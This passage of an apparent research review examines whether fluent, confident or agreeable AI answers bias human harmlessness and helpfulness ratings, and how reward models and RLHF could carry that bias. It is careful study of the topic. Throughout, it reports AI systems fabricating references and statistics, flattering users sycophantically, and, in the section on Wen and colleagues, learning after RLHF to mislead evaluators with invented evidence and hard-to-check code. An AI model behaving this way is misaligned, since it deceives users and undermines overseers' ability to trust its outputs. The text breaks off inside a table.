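A model can also make a wrong answer more believable by explaining it. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked language models to argue for the second-best answer to 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense. When the question was what governments sometimes have too much of, a model argued for "trouble" and ended by saying that this answer was definitely correct.

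Crowdworkers rated how convincing each answer was (1, 3 or 5) before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's raised it only from 3.66 to 3.72 and GPT-3.5's only from 3.74 to 3.84. Crowdworkers rated GPT-4's explanations highly for fluency (4.85) and factual correctness (4.68).

The smaller increases mean little in practice, and even the largest is weaker evidence than it looks. Ratings given before anyone had read an explanation should not depend on which model wrote it, but they differed by up to 0.78 points between models, which is more than any explanation raised them. It is also debatable whether "trouble" is wrong. The experiment shows that a fluent argument can make a doubtful answer more convincing, but it doesn't separate the effect of the argument's wording from that of its reasons, and it didn't examine harm.

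Confidence carries some information about accuracy. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people perceived genuine answers as 9.5 points more confident than invented ones. The gap between answers of either kind and refusals was much larger, at 45.6 points. A rater who relied on confidence would therefore do slightly better than chance at spotting invented answers, and would mainly learn whether the model had answered at all.

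References make an answer look more competent because they imply that someone could check it, but models often invent them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested answers about a common skin condition. Between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A rater who rewarded citations without checking them would favour the two models that always supplied some.

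It is less clear whether people do reward them. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 254 people held 551 conversations with chatbots and tried to expose the chatbots' faults. Participants' trust in the chatbots increased whether or not they found a problem. The researchers list a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations among the things that led users to mistake competence for reliability. They think people look for obvious faults, such as instructions for a bomb, and overlook subtle ones, such as social bias.

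That comes close to describing a competence halo, but trust may also have risen because the chatbots were helpful or passed most of the tests. Varying only the references, or only formatting such as headings and bold type, would help separate these explanations.

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is safe should say so, if the form allows it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people largely stop admitting ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice would rarely help.

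In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with pre-written wrong advice, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically and the rates were 35% and 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing to ask.

Accuracy also fell. When no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without it.

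In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The incentive made those with AI somewhat more accurate, but they still declined far less often than people without it. In the last experiment, they declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people with the same incentive but no AI.

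Taking advice and rating both require someone to decide whether to accept a fluent answer that they can't easily check. If raters behave like these participants, a "can't tell" button won't be enough, because the answer will make them feel they can tell.

The participants also had a different task from raters. They needed an answer to write down, and the AI supplied one, whereas a rater's job is to find fault. Some may have submitted the AI's answer without much believing it, although the high confidence ratings suggest that many did believe it. All the advice came from the same model without deliberate changes in tone, so the experiments show the effect of having an answer available, not the effect of making it sound more competent. Wrong answers about cartoon turtles are also harmless, and people might be slower to accept advice about chest pain.

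### Could agreement explain the results?

People may favour a bad answer because it agrees with them rather than because it sounds competent. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one of these approaches.

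The affirming replies did some damage by making people surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants still rated these replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. They also had more trust in the source's ability (performance trust, 0.43 to 0.68 points higher) and in its integrity (moral trust, 0.45 to 0.68 points higher).

Moral trust is closer to harmlessness than accuracy is, and here people placed more of it in the replies with worse effects. The researchers varied agreement, which raised ratings of both capability and morality. Someone who saw only that the two ratings rose together might conclude that competence had produced a halo. People could make the same mistake with ordinary rating data whenever the polished response also tells users what they want to hear.

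Part of the effect may come from disliking criticism rather than liking approval. The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approving. Hired annotators may also react less strongly, since they usually rate replies to someone else's question.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of replies, which were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style alone had no clear effect on ratings of quality or on either kind of trust, although affirmation raised moral trust less when the reply was warm. As with Zhang and Zhao's chatbots, both styles may have been equally fluent, so the comparison is weak evidence about competence cues.

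Agreement is a poor explanation for Hosking and colleagues' findings. Requests to summarize an article or describe a product seldom contain an opinion for the model to endorse, yet crowdworkers still reported fewer errors in assertive answers. Agreement fits some of the medical results better. The patient who asked about lung surgery may have preferred "it might help" to "No", regardless of how well either answer was written. In real conversations, agreement can also be mistaken for expertise. Participants often called the affirming chatbots "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots were only repeating the user's view.

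## Do harmlessness labels and red-team ratings show the bias?

Most of the experiments so far gave members of the public a task that researchers had designed. Developers have more direct evidence from paid raters, who chose which of two responses was more harmful. Anthropic has published a large collection of these choices, and other researchers have audited it. The audits don't show a competence halo in the harmlessness choices. Raters often chose a garbled or useless response as the less harmful one. The signs that raters like an authoritative tone and dislike hedging come from choices about helpfulness, or from data that mix several kinds of choice.

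### How Anthropic collected the data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers did two tasks in which they chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they red-teamed the model and chose the more harmful response. The two tasks produced separate datasets, an early case of decoupled annotation. The main round of data collection yielded about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

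In the harmlessness task, red-teamers chose the more harmful of two responses, and Anthropic counted the other as less harmful. In Myers and Everett's studies, intelligence made an AI seem more moral but not reliably less dangerous, so a halo may be weaker in this task than if raters had to pick the more ethical response.

The workers lived in the US, and Anthropic found most of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and some on the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose a group of "select" workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't check how well they chose between responses. It guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, which is much like the inference a rater with a competence halo would make. But workers' performance as reviewers of other people's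 conversations matched poorly with spot checks of the conversations they had written, although both measures were noisy.

A second, less closely vetted group mostly did red-teaming. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and told red-teamers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave much fuller guidance for the helpfulness task, telling workers to distrust strong factual claims and made-up statistics and to favour suitably humble answers.

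Despite this guidance, Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A link takes seconds to check, so workers who preferred these responses were probably responding to what looked like a source, though some of the responses may have been better in other ways. This evidence is only about helpfulness.

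Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent its select workers ideas for red-teaming. One was to ask the model for important information and treat errors, or only "confident inaccuracy", as harmful. A worker who followed this advice would penalize a confident tone in an answer they knew was wrong. But the same tone might stop a worker who hadn't checked the answer from noticing the error. Confidence could therefore move the label in either direction, depending on how careful the worker was.

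Anthropic researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers around 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample came from the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, so agreement on harmlessness alone could be higher or lower.

The data have some protection against forced choices between equally safe responses. Workers indicated how strong each preference was, and Anthropic discarded the comparisons where they chose the weakest option, so good writing would have had to produce more than a slight preference to affect the data. The remaining comparisons all had equal weight, regardless of how strong the preference was.

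### How red-teamers rated their own attempts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-teaming more fully. 324 workers made 38,961 attempts, with about 50 of the workers making about 80% of them. After each conversation, the red-teamer rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in making the model say something bad. Red-teamers reported success about 35% of the time.

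To see whether other people agreed, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original red-teamer was .32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to .49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to .55 when they also left out the red-teamer's rating.

That last increase suggests that red-teamers judged their own attempts by a slightly different standard from the reviewers. They knew what they had been trying to get, and may have counted a response as a success when it seemed unremarkable to others. But the reviewers all came from Upwork and could discuss the work in a shared chat channel, which alone might explain why they agreed more with one another.

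### Which responses counted as harmless

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the harmlessness part of the data. They read a random tenth of the 42,000 responses that counted as less harmful and sorted them into three groups.

| Response that counted as less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
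| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model had failed | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complied with the request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

The unhelpful responses included strings of punctuation, repetitions of the question and replies that misunderstood it. They made up a far larger share of the winners than good refusals did, though they should rarely have won if sounding competent were enough to make a response seem safe. Any halo in these data is therefore too weak to overcome an obvious difference in content. This isn't a demanding test, because a string of punctuation is harmless and the alternative was often toxic. Pairs in which a garbled response appeared beside a clear refusal would be more informative. Both responses would be safe, but a rater influenced by a competence halo should call the garbled one more harmful.

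The design of the task may also have favoured useless responses. Red-teamers had to continue the conversation from whichever response they chose, so someone hoping to draw out worse behaviour would want a response that had at least understood the request. Some coherent responses may therefore have been labelled "more harmful" because they were more promising to work with. This would work against a halo effect in the labels without changing how harmful people thought the responses were.

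A halo would be hardest to detect among the 43.7% of winning responses that were harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the red-teamers' view that the losing response was worse, so their audit can't show whether it was. For example, one response might use a slur while the other argues, in calm and well-written prose, that a minority group is inferior. Many people would call the slur more harmful, and they may be right, but the calm response might persuade more readers. If raters judged the calm response less harmful because it sounds reasonable, that would be a competence halo, and in this audit it would look like a sensible choice of the less harmful response.

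Some prompts, such as the question of whether time only flows forward, could hardly have produced a harmful response. Workers' choices on these prompts would be useful for studying the effect of writing quality, because the responses differ very little in actual harm. There may be few such prompts, however, and the rule for discarding weak preferences should have removed some of them.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) looked for simpler patterns in the same dataset. Responses that an automatic detector rated as more toxic were more likely to lose, although winners and losers overlapped a good deal in toxicity. Winning responses averaged 956 characters and losing ones 940. Length, politeness and sentiment had little influence, and refusals didn't reliably win or lose. The paper doesn't report separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness, so workers could have preferred long,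 detailed answers in one task and short refusals in the other, and the overall difference in length would still be small. The audit also measured few competence cues, since politeness and sentiment are weak signs of ability.

### Authority in the helpfulness choices

The closest look at competence cues used only the helpfulness part. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written, better supported by references, or more authoritative. They defined an authoritative response as one written in a confident, commanding or forceful way that might not express enough nuance. They then used a regression to predict which response the worker had chosen:

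P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. Because all the features are in one equation, each weight estimates what its feature contributes when the others are equal.

No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so a response that was ahead on one feature and level on the rest would win at most about 56% of the time. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Authority was a stronger one in some analyses that left out part of the data or one of the other features.

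Six points is small, but polish usually involves several features. If a response were ahead on three features that each had the maximum effect, the equation would give it a 67% chance of winning. The regression also started from the assumption that most weights were close to zero, so its estimates are somewhat conservative.

The equation predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons not used to fit it, compared with roughly 72% for Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter preference model. So the 23 features seem to account for most of what was predictable about the workers' choices.

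Truthfulness was one of the features, so the effect of authority should not be due to authoritative answers being more accurate. But GPT-4 labeled which answer was more truthful, and tone may have affected its labels too. If it tended to label confident answers as more truthful, some of the effect of confidence would be counted as an effect of truthfulness, and the weight for authority would be too low. If it missed real differences in accuracy, the weight could be too high.

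The workers were supposed to choose the more helpful answer, and someone who wants help may reasonably prefer clear, firm advice, so their choices don't yet show a competence halo. The finding bears on harmlessness only if people who like authority in a helpful answer also treat it as a sign of safety, and we can't tell that from the helpfulness choices.

### Raters dislike hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure". The datasets had helped train an open reward model. One was Anthropic's, and the others included comparisons of summaries and of answers to questions. They didn't report results by dataset, so the findings concern a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and general quality.

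Hedges appeared in 5.02% of losing responses and 4.47% of winning ones. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatically certain text. Emphatic text also appeared slightly more often in losing responses (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%), and plain text won 9% more often against it.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. Hosking and colleagues' tone experiment suggested the same.

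Another of their experiments helps explain why emphasis adds so little. They showed 25 people trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" can hardly make it sound more confident and may seem odd.

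Hedged answers may also lose because they are worse answers. Zhou and colleagues counted words without checking whether the doubt was justified. One of their datasets, judging by its name, was synthetic and may not reflect human choices in the same way as the others.

Hedging matters for harmlessness because a hedge can protect the user, as in the earlier example of the lump. In its helpfulness guidance, Anthropic told workers to expect more humility on important or sensitive questions. If workers still preferred unhedged answers to those questions, they would be rewarding less safe advice, but the pooled figures don't show whether they preferred them on medical questions or mainly on trivial ones.

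### Jokes, informality and refusals

Sharma and colleagues chose their features in advance, so they could only find preferences they had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in data without a preset list of features. Raters of Anthropic's data tended to prefer responses without jokes or informal language, while Reddit users liked both. Formal language is a competence cue, so this fits the idea that raters reward professionalism. It also fits the simpler explanation that people doing paid work, often on unpleasant subjects, found jokes inappropriate.

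The same analysis shows that overall preferences are a poor measure of safety. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, Movva and colleagues found that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Those users presumably wanted an answer and didn't think the toxic answers were safer. No one had asked them to look for harm, so a researcher who treated their votes as harmlessness ratings would wrongly conclude that people can't recognise harm.

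### When the more competent answer is the more harmful one

Competence makes an answer to a dangerous request more harmful, so red-teamers are right to rate a precise, workable answer as more harmful than a vague one.

A rater who can't tell whether the answer would work has to guess from the wording, and can be wrong in two ways. The table illustrates what might happen if raters without specialist knowledge relied entirely on competence cues. It isn't based on data.

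| Response to a dangerous request | Would it work? | Specialist's judgement | Non-specialist's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and confident | Yes | Very harmful | Very harmful |
| Detailed and confident | No | Much less harmful | Very harmful |
| Brief and clumsy | Yes | Very harmful | Less harmful |
| Brief and clumsy | No | Much less harmful | Less harmful |

The non-specialist misjudges the answers in the second and third rows. Underrating the harm of a clumsy answer that works is more serious than overrating the harm of a confident but useless one, because a model trained on the overrated answer would only learn to avoid something that wouldn't have helped anyone. If the two answers were compared, the non-specialist would pick the useless one as more harmful, and the one that works would enter the data as the safer response.

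This is the opposite of a competence halo, because competence cues make a response seem less safe than it is. A non-specialist could show both biases, rating a polished answer about painkillers as too safe and one about poisons as too harmful.

Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that the red-teamers who asked about weapons or illegal drugs knew enough chemistry to say how harmful the answers were. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers flag conversations that needed an expert. They had also asked workers to rate how harmful each response was and how "actionable", meaning how far someone could act on it. Those ratings could have shown whether detailed nonsense struck people as usable, but the researchers saw no clear pattern in them and didn't report them. Workers may have been unable to judge these things, or the questions may just have been badly worded.

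In a less technical example, some red-teamers tried to get private details about people, and the model sometimes gave them invented addresses. Ganguli and colleagues checked one and found that no such place existed. Other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to verify. A red-teamer who sees a correctly formatted address has little reason to doubt it, and would probably rate the response as a serious breach of privacy.

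Whether that rating is a mistake depends on what harmlessness means. An invented address is less harmful than a real one if judged by its effects, but equally bad if judged by what the model was willing to do, since the next address might be real. Anthropic's red-teamers rated how far they had succeeded in making the model "say something bad", which sounds more like a question about willingness. If so, a rater who treats useless and useful instructions alike isn't biased and doesn't need to know chemistry. Expertise matters a great deal if raters are meant to judge effects. Because "harmful" was undefined, different workers probably interpreted it differently.

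The opposite effect is unlikely to dominate Anthropic's data, because most of the red-teaming didn't involve technical instructions. The five most common subjects in the reviewed conversations were discrimination, hate speech, violence and incitement, unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Raters don't need special training to recognise an insult. Red-teamers succeeded relatively often with unethical but non-violent behaviour, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest this may be because it is subtler. Competence cues might have more effect there, since well-phrased advice on misleading an employer can sound like ordinary career advice.

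The best way to test for either bias would be to have specialists and ordinary raters judge the same responses, then check which ones the two groups disagreed about and whether the ordinary raters were too lenient towards polished advice and too harsh towards polished instructions for doing harm. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is only a rough substitute. The researchers were experts on language models rather than on weapons or medicine, and their disagreements with the crowdworkers could have had many causes, including different ideas of what counts as harm.

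### Fluency and safety scores from the same person

Anthropic's red-teamers never scored how well a response was written. The PRISM dataset comes closer, because its participants gave feedback on several qualities, including fluency and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes it as covering 1,500 people in 75 countries and responses from 21 language models, and as including details of each participant's background.

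The correlation between the two scores would not be enough to show the bias, because it would include true halo, the real correlation between the two qualities. The 21 models varied in quality, and the better ones were probably both more fluent and safer. Generous participants would also score everything highly, which would make any two scores rise together even if nobody confused one quality with the other.

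With the participants' details and the range of models, researchers could compare each person's scores with that person's own average, to remove any general tendency to score generously, and compare conversations with the same model, to remove much of the difference in model quality. Even then, fluency and safety could really fall together, because the same model can handle one topic well and another badly. Inconsistent scoring could also hide a halo by pulling the correlation towards zero.

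PRISM could still help identify who is most likely to show a halo. If the correlation were much higher among, for example, people who rarely used chatbots than among frequent users talking to the same models, differences between the models couldn't explain the gap. Researchers would still need to rule out that the gap arose because the two groups asked about different things.

### When raters disagree about harm

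To say that raters scored a polished response as too harmless, a researcher needs to know how harmless it really is. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, show how hard that can be. They had a language model write prompts at graded levels of harm, from innocent to clearly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. Then 100 people rated how harmful each prompt was, from 0 to 100. The study can show how much people differ over harm, but it can't test for a competence halo because the raters never saw any responses.

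The ratings broadly followed the intended levels (correlation of .59). Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about self-harm that referred to academic literature. Some may have thought the scholarly phrasing signaled a legitimate purpose, while others may have thought the subject dangerous regardless of phrasing.

Raters gave higher harm ratings if they had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Taken separately, these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and about 7% when Li and colleagues accounted for combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Raters responded more strongly to direct dangers such as crime and harm to children than to psychological or social harm.

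These differences affect what a label means even if wording has no influence. About two thirds of the red-teamers who answered Anthropic's background survey had a degree, roughly twice the share in the US population. If education lowers harm ratings of responses as it does for prompts, a group with fewer graduates would have rated the same responses as more harmful, and neither group would necessarily be wrong.

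A borderline response may have no single correct score from which to measure a halo. One person may give it 30 and another 70 because they care about different things. A claim that raters are too lenient is safest where nearly everyone who understands the facts would agree, as with an overdose.

Disagreement is less of a problem when testing whether wording changes ratings. If a researcher randomly assigns raters to see either the plain or the polished version of a response, both groups should have a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. A difference between their average ratings then comes from the wording, even if no one knows the right score. Experts still have to check whether the wording changed the real harm, but that is often easier than agreeing on exactly how harmful a response is.

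Disagreement also makes small effects harder to detect, but the public datasets are large enough to compensate. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was an increase in a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If polish had an effect that large, about 540 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an increase of one percentage point would take about 20,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's harmlessness data contain twice that many.

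But those comparisons aren't independent, because so few people made most of them. If 50 workers did most of the red-teaming, the habits of a handful could look like a general human bias, and two or three who disliked long answers could hide a real one. More comparisons from the same workers would measure their habits more precisely but wouldn't show whether anyone else shares them. A few hundred people making 20 choices each would show that better than 50 people making a thousand each.

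## How would the bias pass from ratings into a trained model?

If a competence halo consistently affects raters' choices, the reward model will learn it, and training will then make polished responses more common. A simple equation shows how strong the effect could be. Experiments have tested parts of this process, but mostly for correctness rather than harmlessness.

### From a biased choice to a biased reward

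Suppose every response has a true harmlessness *h* and an apparent competence *c*, and that raters choose between responses A and B like this:

P(A beats B) = σ(Δh + λΔc)

Δh is how much more harmless A is than B, Δc is how much more competent A seems, and λ is the strength of the halo, which is 0 for unbiased raters. σ turns the sum into a probability, as in Sharma and colleagues' regression. Raters with a λ of 0.5 treat two points of apparent competence as worth one point of harmlessness.

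Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also use. It gives each response a score *R* and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Training adjusts the scores until they make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With enough data, and a reward model that can detect both qualities, the two formulas have to agree for every pair. That requires:

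R = h + λc

The reward model's score includes the halo. The scores for each prompt may also include a constant, but it cancels out when comparing responses to that prompt. Testing the reward model on more choices by the same raters would not reveal the bias, because the model predicts those choices as well as possible.

If λ is 0.5, a polished response with *h* = 0 and *c* = 3 scores 1.5, while a plain one with *h* = 1 and *c* = 0 scores 1. Raters therefore prefer the less safe response 62% of the time, compared with 27% without the halo effect.

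Adding raters doesn't help, because voting removes random mistakes but strengthens a bias that the raters share. If five people judge independently and the majority decides, the less safe response wins about 72% of the time. Without a halo, the same vote would cut its win rate from 27% to 12%. The less safe response can also win more often than not when only some raters have the halo. If half the raters had a λ of 0 and half a λ of 1, it would still win 57% of individual comparisons.

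The example probably exaggerates the problem. Its raters would choose the polished response over an equally safe plain one 82% of the time, whereas the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression on helpfulness choices was a 56% chance of winning, which corresponds to a λΔc of only 0.24. With a halo that size, the less safe response in the example would win 32% of the time, up from 27% with no halo. Raters would favour the less safe response only when the two were close in safety.

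Unbiased raters can also produce a biased reward model. Suppose polished responses in the training data really are safer on average, and the reward model can't distinguish a correct dose from a wrong one. Scoring polished responses higher then helps it predict the raters' choices, but it will also give higher scores to polished responses with wrong doses. The real link between polish and safety in the data (a true halo) has produced a scoring error in the reward model (an illusory halo). A reward model's preference for polish therefore doesn't prove that its raters were biased.

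### Why training may raise polish more than safety

In RLHF, developers adjust the chatbot to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is usually a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different responses have moved. The ideal result of this training has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^((h + λc)/β)

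High-scoring responses become more common, and a smaller β makes the change larger. Suppose that *h* and *c* vary independently among the original model's responses to a prompt, each following a normal curve, with standard deviations s_h and s_c. The averages then change as follows:

rise in harmlessness = s_h² / β

rise in apparent competence = λs_c² / β

Training can more easily raise the quality that varies more across the original model's responses, because some responses already have plenty of it and training only has to make those more common. Tone probably varies a good deal, since a model can give the same advice hesitantly or firmly. But if the model never produces the right dose, for example, this training has no correct responses to make more common.

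With a λ of 0.5, a β of 1, and standard deviations of 1 for harmlessness and 2 for apparent competence, harmlessness rises by 1 point and apparent competence by 2. The reward rises by 2, and half of that comes from apparent competence. If developers then test the chatbot with people who have the same halo, the improvement in harmlessness will look twice as large as it is. Without the halo, the same amount of drift would have raised harmlessness by 1.4 points.

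In this example, the halo wastes some of the training without making the chatbot less safe. It could make the chatbot less safe if responses that seem more competent tend to be less harmless, for instance because warnings and hedges protect users but make advice sound less assured. If harmlessness and apparent competence have a correlation of ρ, the rise in harmlessness becomes (s_h² + λρs_h s_c) / β. With the numbers above, this can't fall below zero. If apparent competence had a standard deviation of 4, any correlation below −.5 would make the chatbot less safe. The halo therefore reduces safety only when the negative correlation is fairly strong and either the halo is strong or apparent competence varies much more than harmlessness.

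Doubling the penalty's weight, β, halves both rises but leaves their ratio unchanged. The penalty can stop a chatbot's prose from becoming absurdly ornate, but it doesn't direct training towards safety.

A developer can train one reward model on helpfulness ratings and another on harmlessness ratings, so that useful answers don't automatically earn safety points. But if polish sways the people who rate harmlessness, the safety model still learns *h* + λ*c*, and giving that model more weight increases the reward for both *h* and *c*.

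Separate scores also help only if the reward model can detect the difference in content. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model from NVIDIA that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only on safety prompts, where the good response was a refusal and the bad one was openly harmful. In mathematics and programming, where the errors were subtler, the scores overlapped heavily.

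### Training that made wrong answers harder to catch

The closest training experiment concerns correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a computer program. Thirty-five people judged whether the reading answers were correct, with access to the story and three minutes for each question. Ten students judged whether the programs were correct, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests.

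The table shows how often these evaluators were wrong and how often they accepted a wrong output. Each cell gives the figure before RLHF, then the figure after.

| Task and source of the reward | All evaluation errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
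| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after its training, although barely more of the outputs were correct. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

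The reading results look like a competence halo on accuracy. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted an argument because of its statistics, which the model had made up. The programming results look different. Evaluators missed errors because the trained model's programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The reward also came from automatic tests rather than human ratings.

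Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiments. The reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the trained model nearly always answered with the same letter.

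They then used a newer model that could read the whole story, gave the reward model the story too, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the missing and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and none of the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Wen told them that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restriction.

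The original result is still informative about an extreme case. The reward model could not detect correctness and the chatbot could rarely improve it, so training mainly rewarded persuasiveness. A harmlessness rater who can't check a drug dose is in much the same position. But such a rater usually judges many other prompts where the danger is easy to see, so training on all the ratings would still reward some real safety. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct, and those models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

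### Rewarding stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models more directly by adding a confidence score to the end of each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), and leaving the rest unchanged. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one, including when raters had rejected the answer.

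This test isolates the effect of wording, but the preference may not come from human raters. Ordinary preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, such as the way people hedge in text. A low confidence score could also be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, but here the researchers assigned the scores at random, which makes them a poor guide.

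Leng and colleagues also found that language models gave themselves higher confidence scores after RLHF. They conclude that ordinary RLHF worsened the match between confidence and accuracy, but their figures are mixed. For Llama 3, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank in nine of 12 comparisons. The model had often become more accurate (from 55% to 74% on one set of mathematics problems), so its high confidence was less misplaced. For the other model, Mistral 7B, most changes were small and went in both directions.

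They corrected the reward models by training them to score high confidence above low confidence on good answers, and low above high on bad ones. On science questions, chatbots trained with the corrected reward models had a gap of 2.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 6.8 after ordinary RLHF, and their accuracy hardly changed. Reward models can therefore learn when confidence is justified, at least if their training data include examples of both justified and unjustified confidence.

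### Jargon, length and layout

When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared plain responses with versions full of jargon, people chose the jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, while reward models scored it higher in 47.5%, just under half. The reward models' training data slightly favoured responses with jargon. This may explain the difference if those responses also had better content and the reward models learned to give higher scores for the jargon itself.

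The researchers then retrained the reward models with extra examples in which a good response beat a bad one they had rewritten to contain jargon, padding or vague claims. The share of pairs in which jargon scored higher fell to about 23%, close to the human figure. All these comparisons were about overall quality, not safety.

RM-Bench includes safety. Liu and colleagues wrote each good and bad response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. They checked whether reward models scored the good response higher when its style was plainer than, the same as, or more elaborate than the bad one's. Length and formatting are only weak competence cues, but the method resembles the crossed design described earlier.

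On harmful requests, the good response refused and the bad one complied. The table shows how often four reward models scored the refusal higher. The last three are the same size, and each was trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset.

| Reward model | Refusal plainer | Same style | Refusal more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
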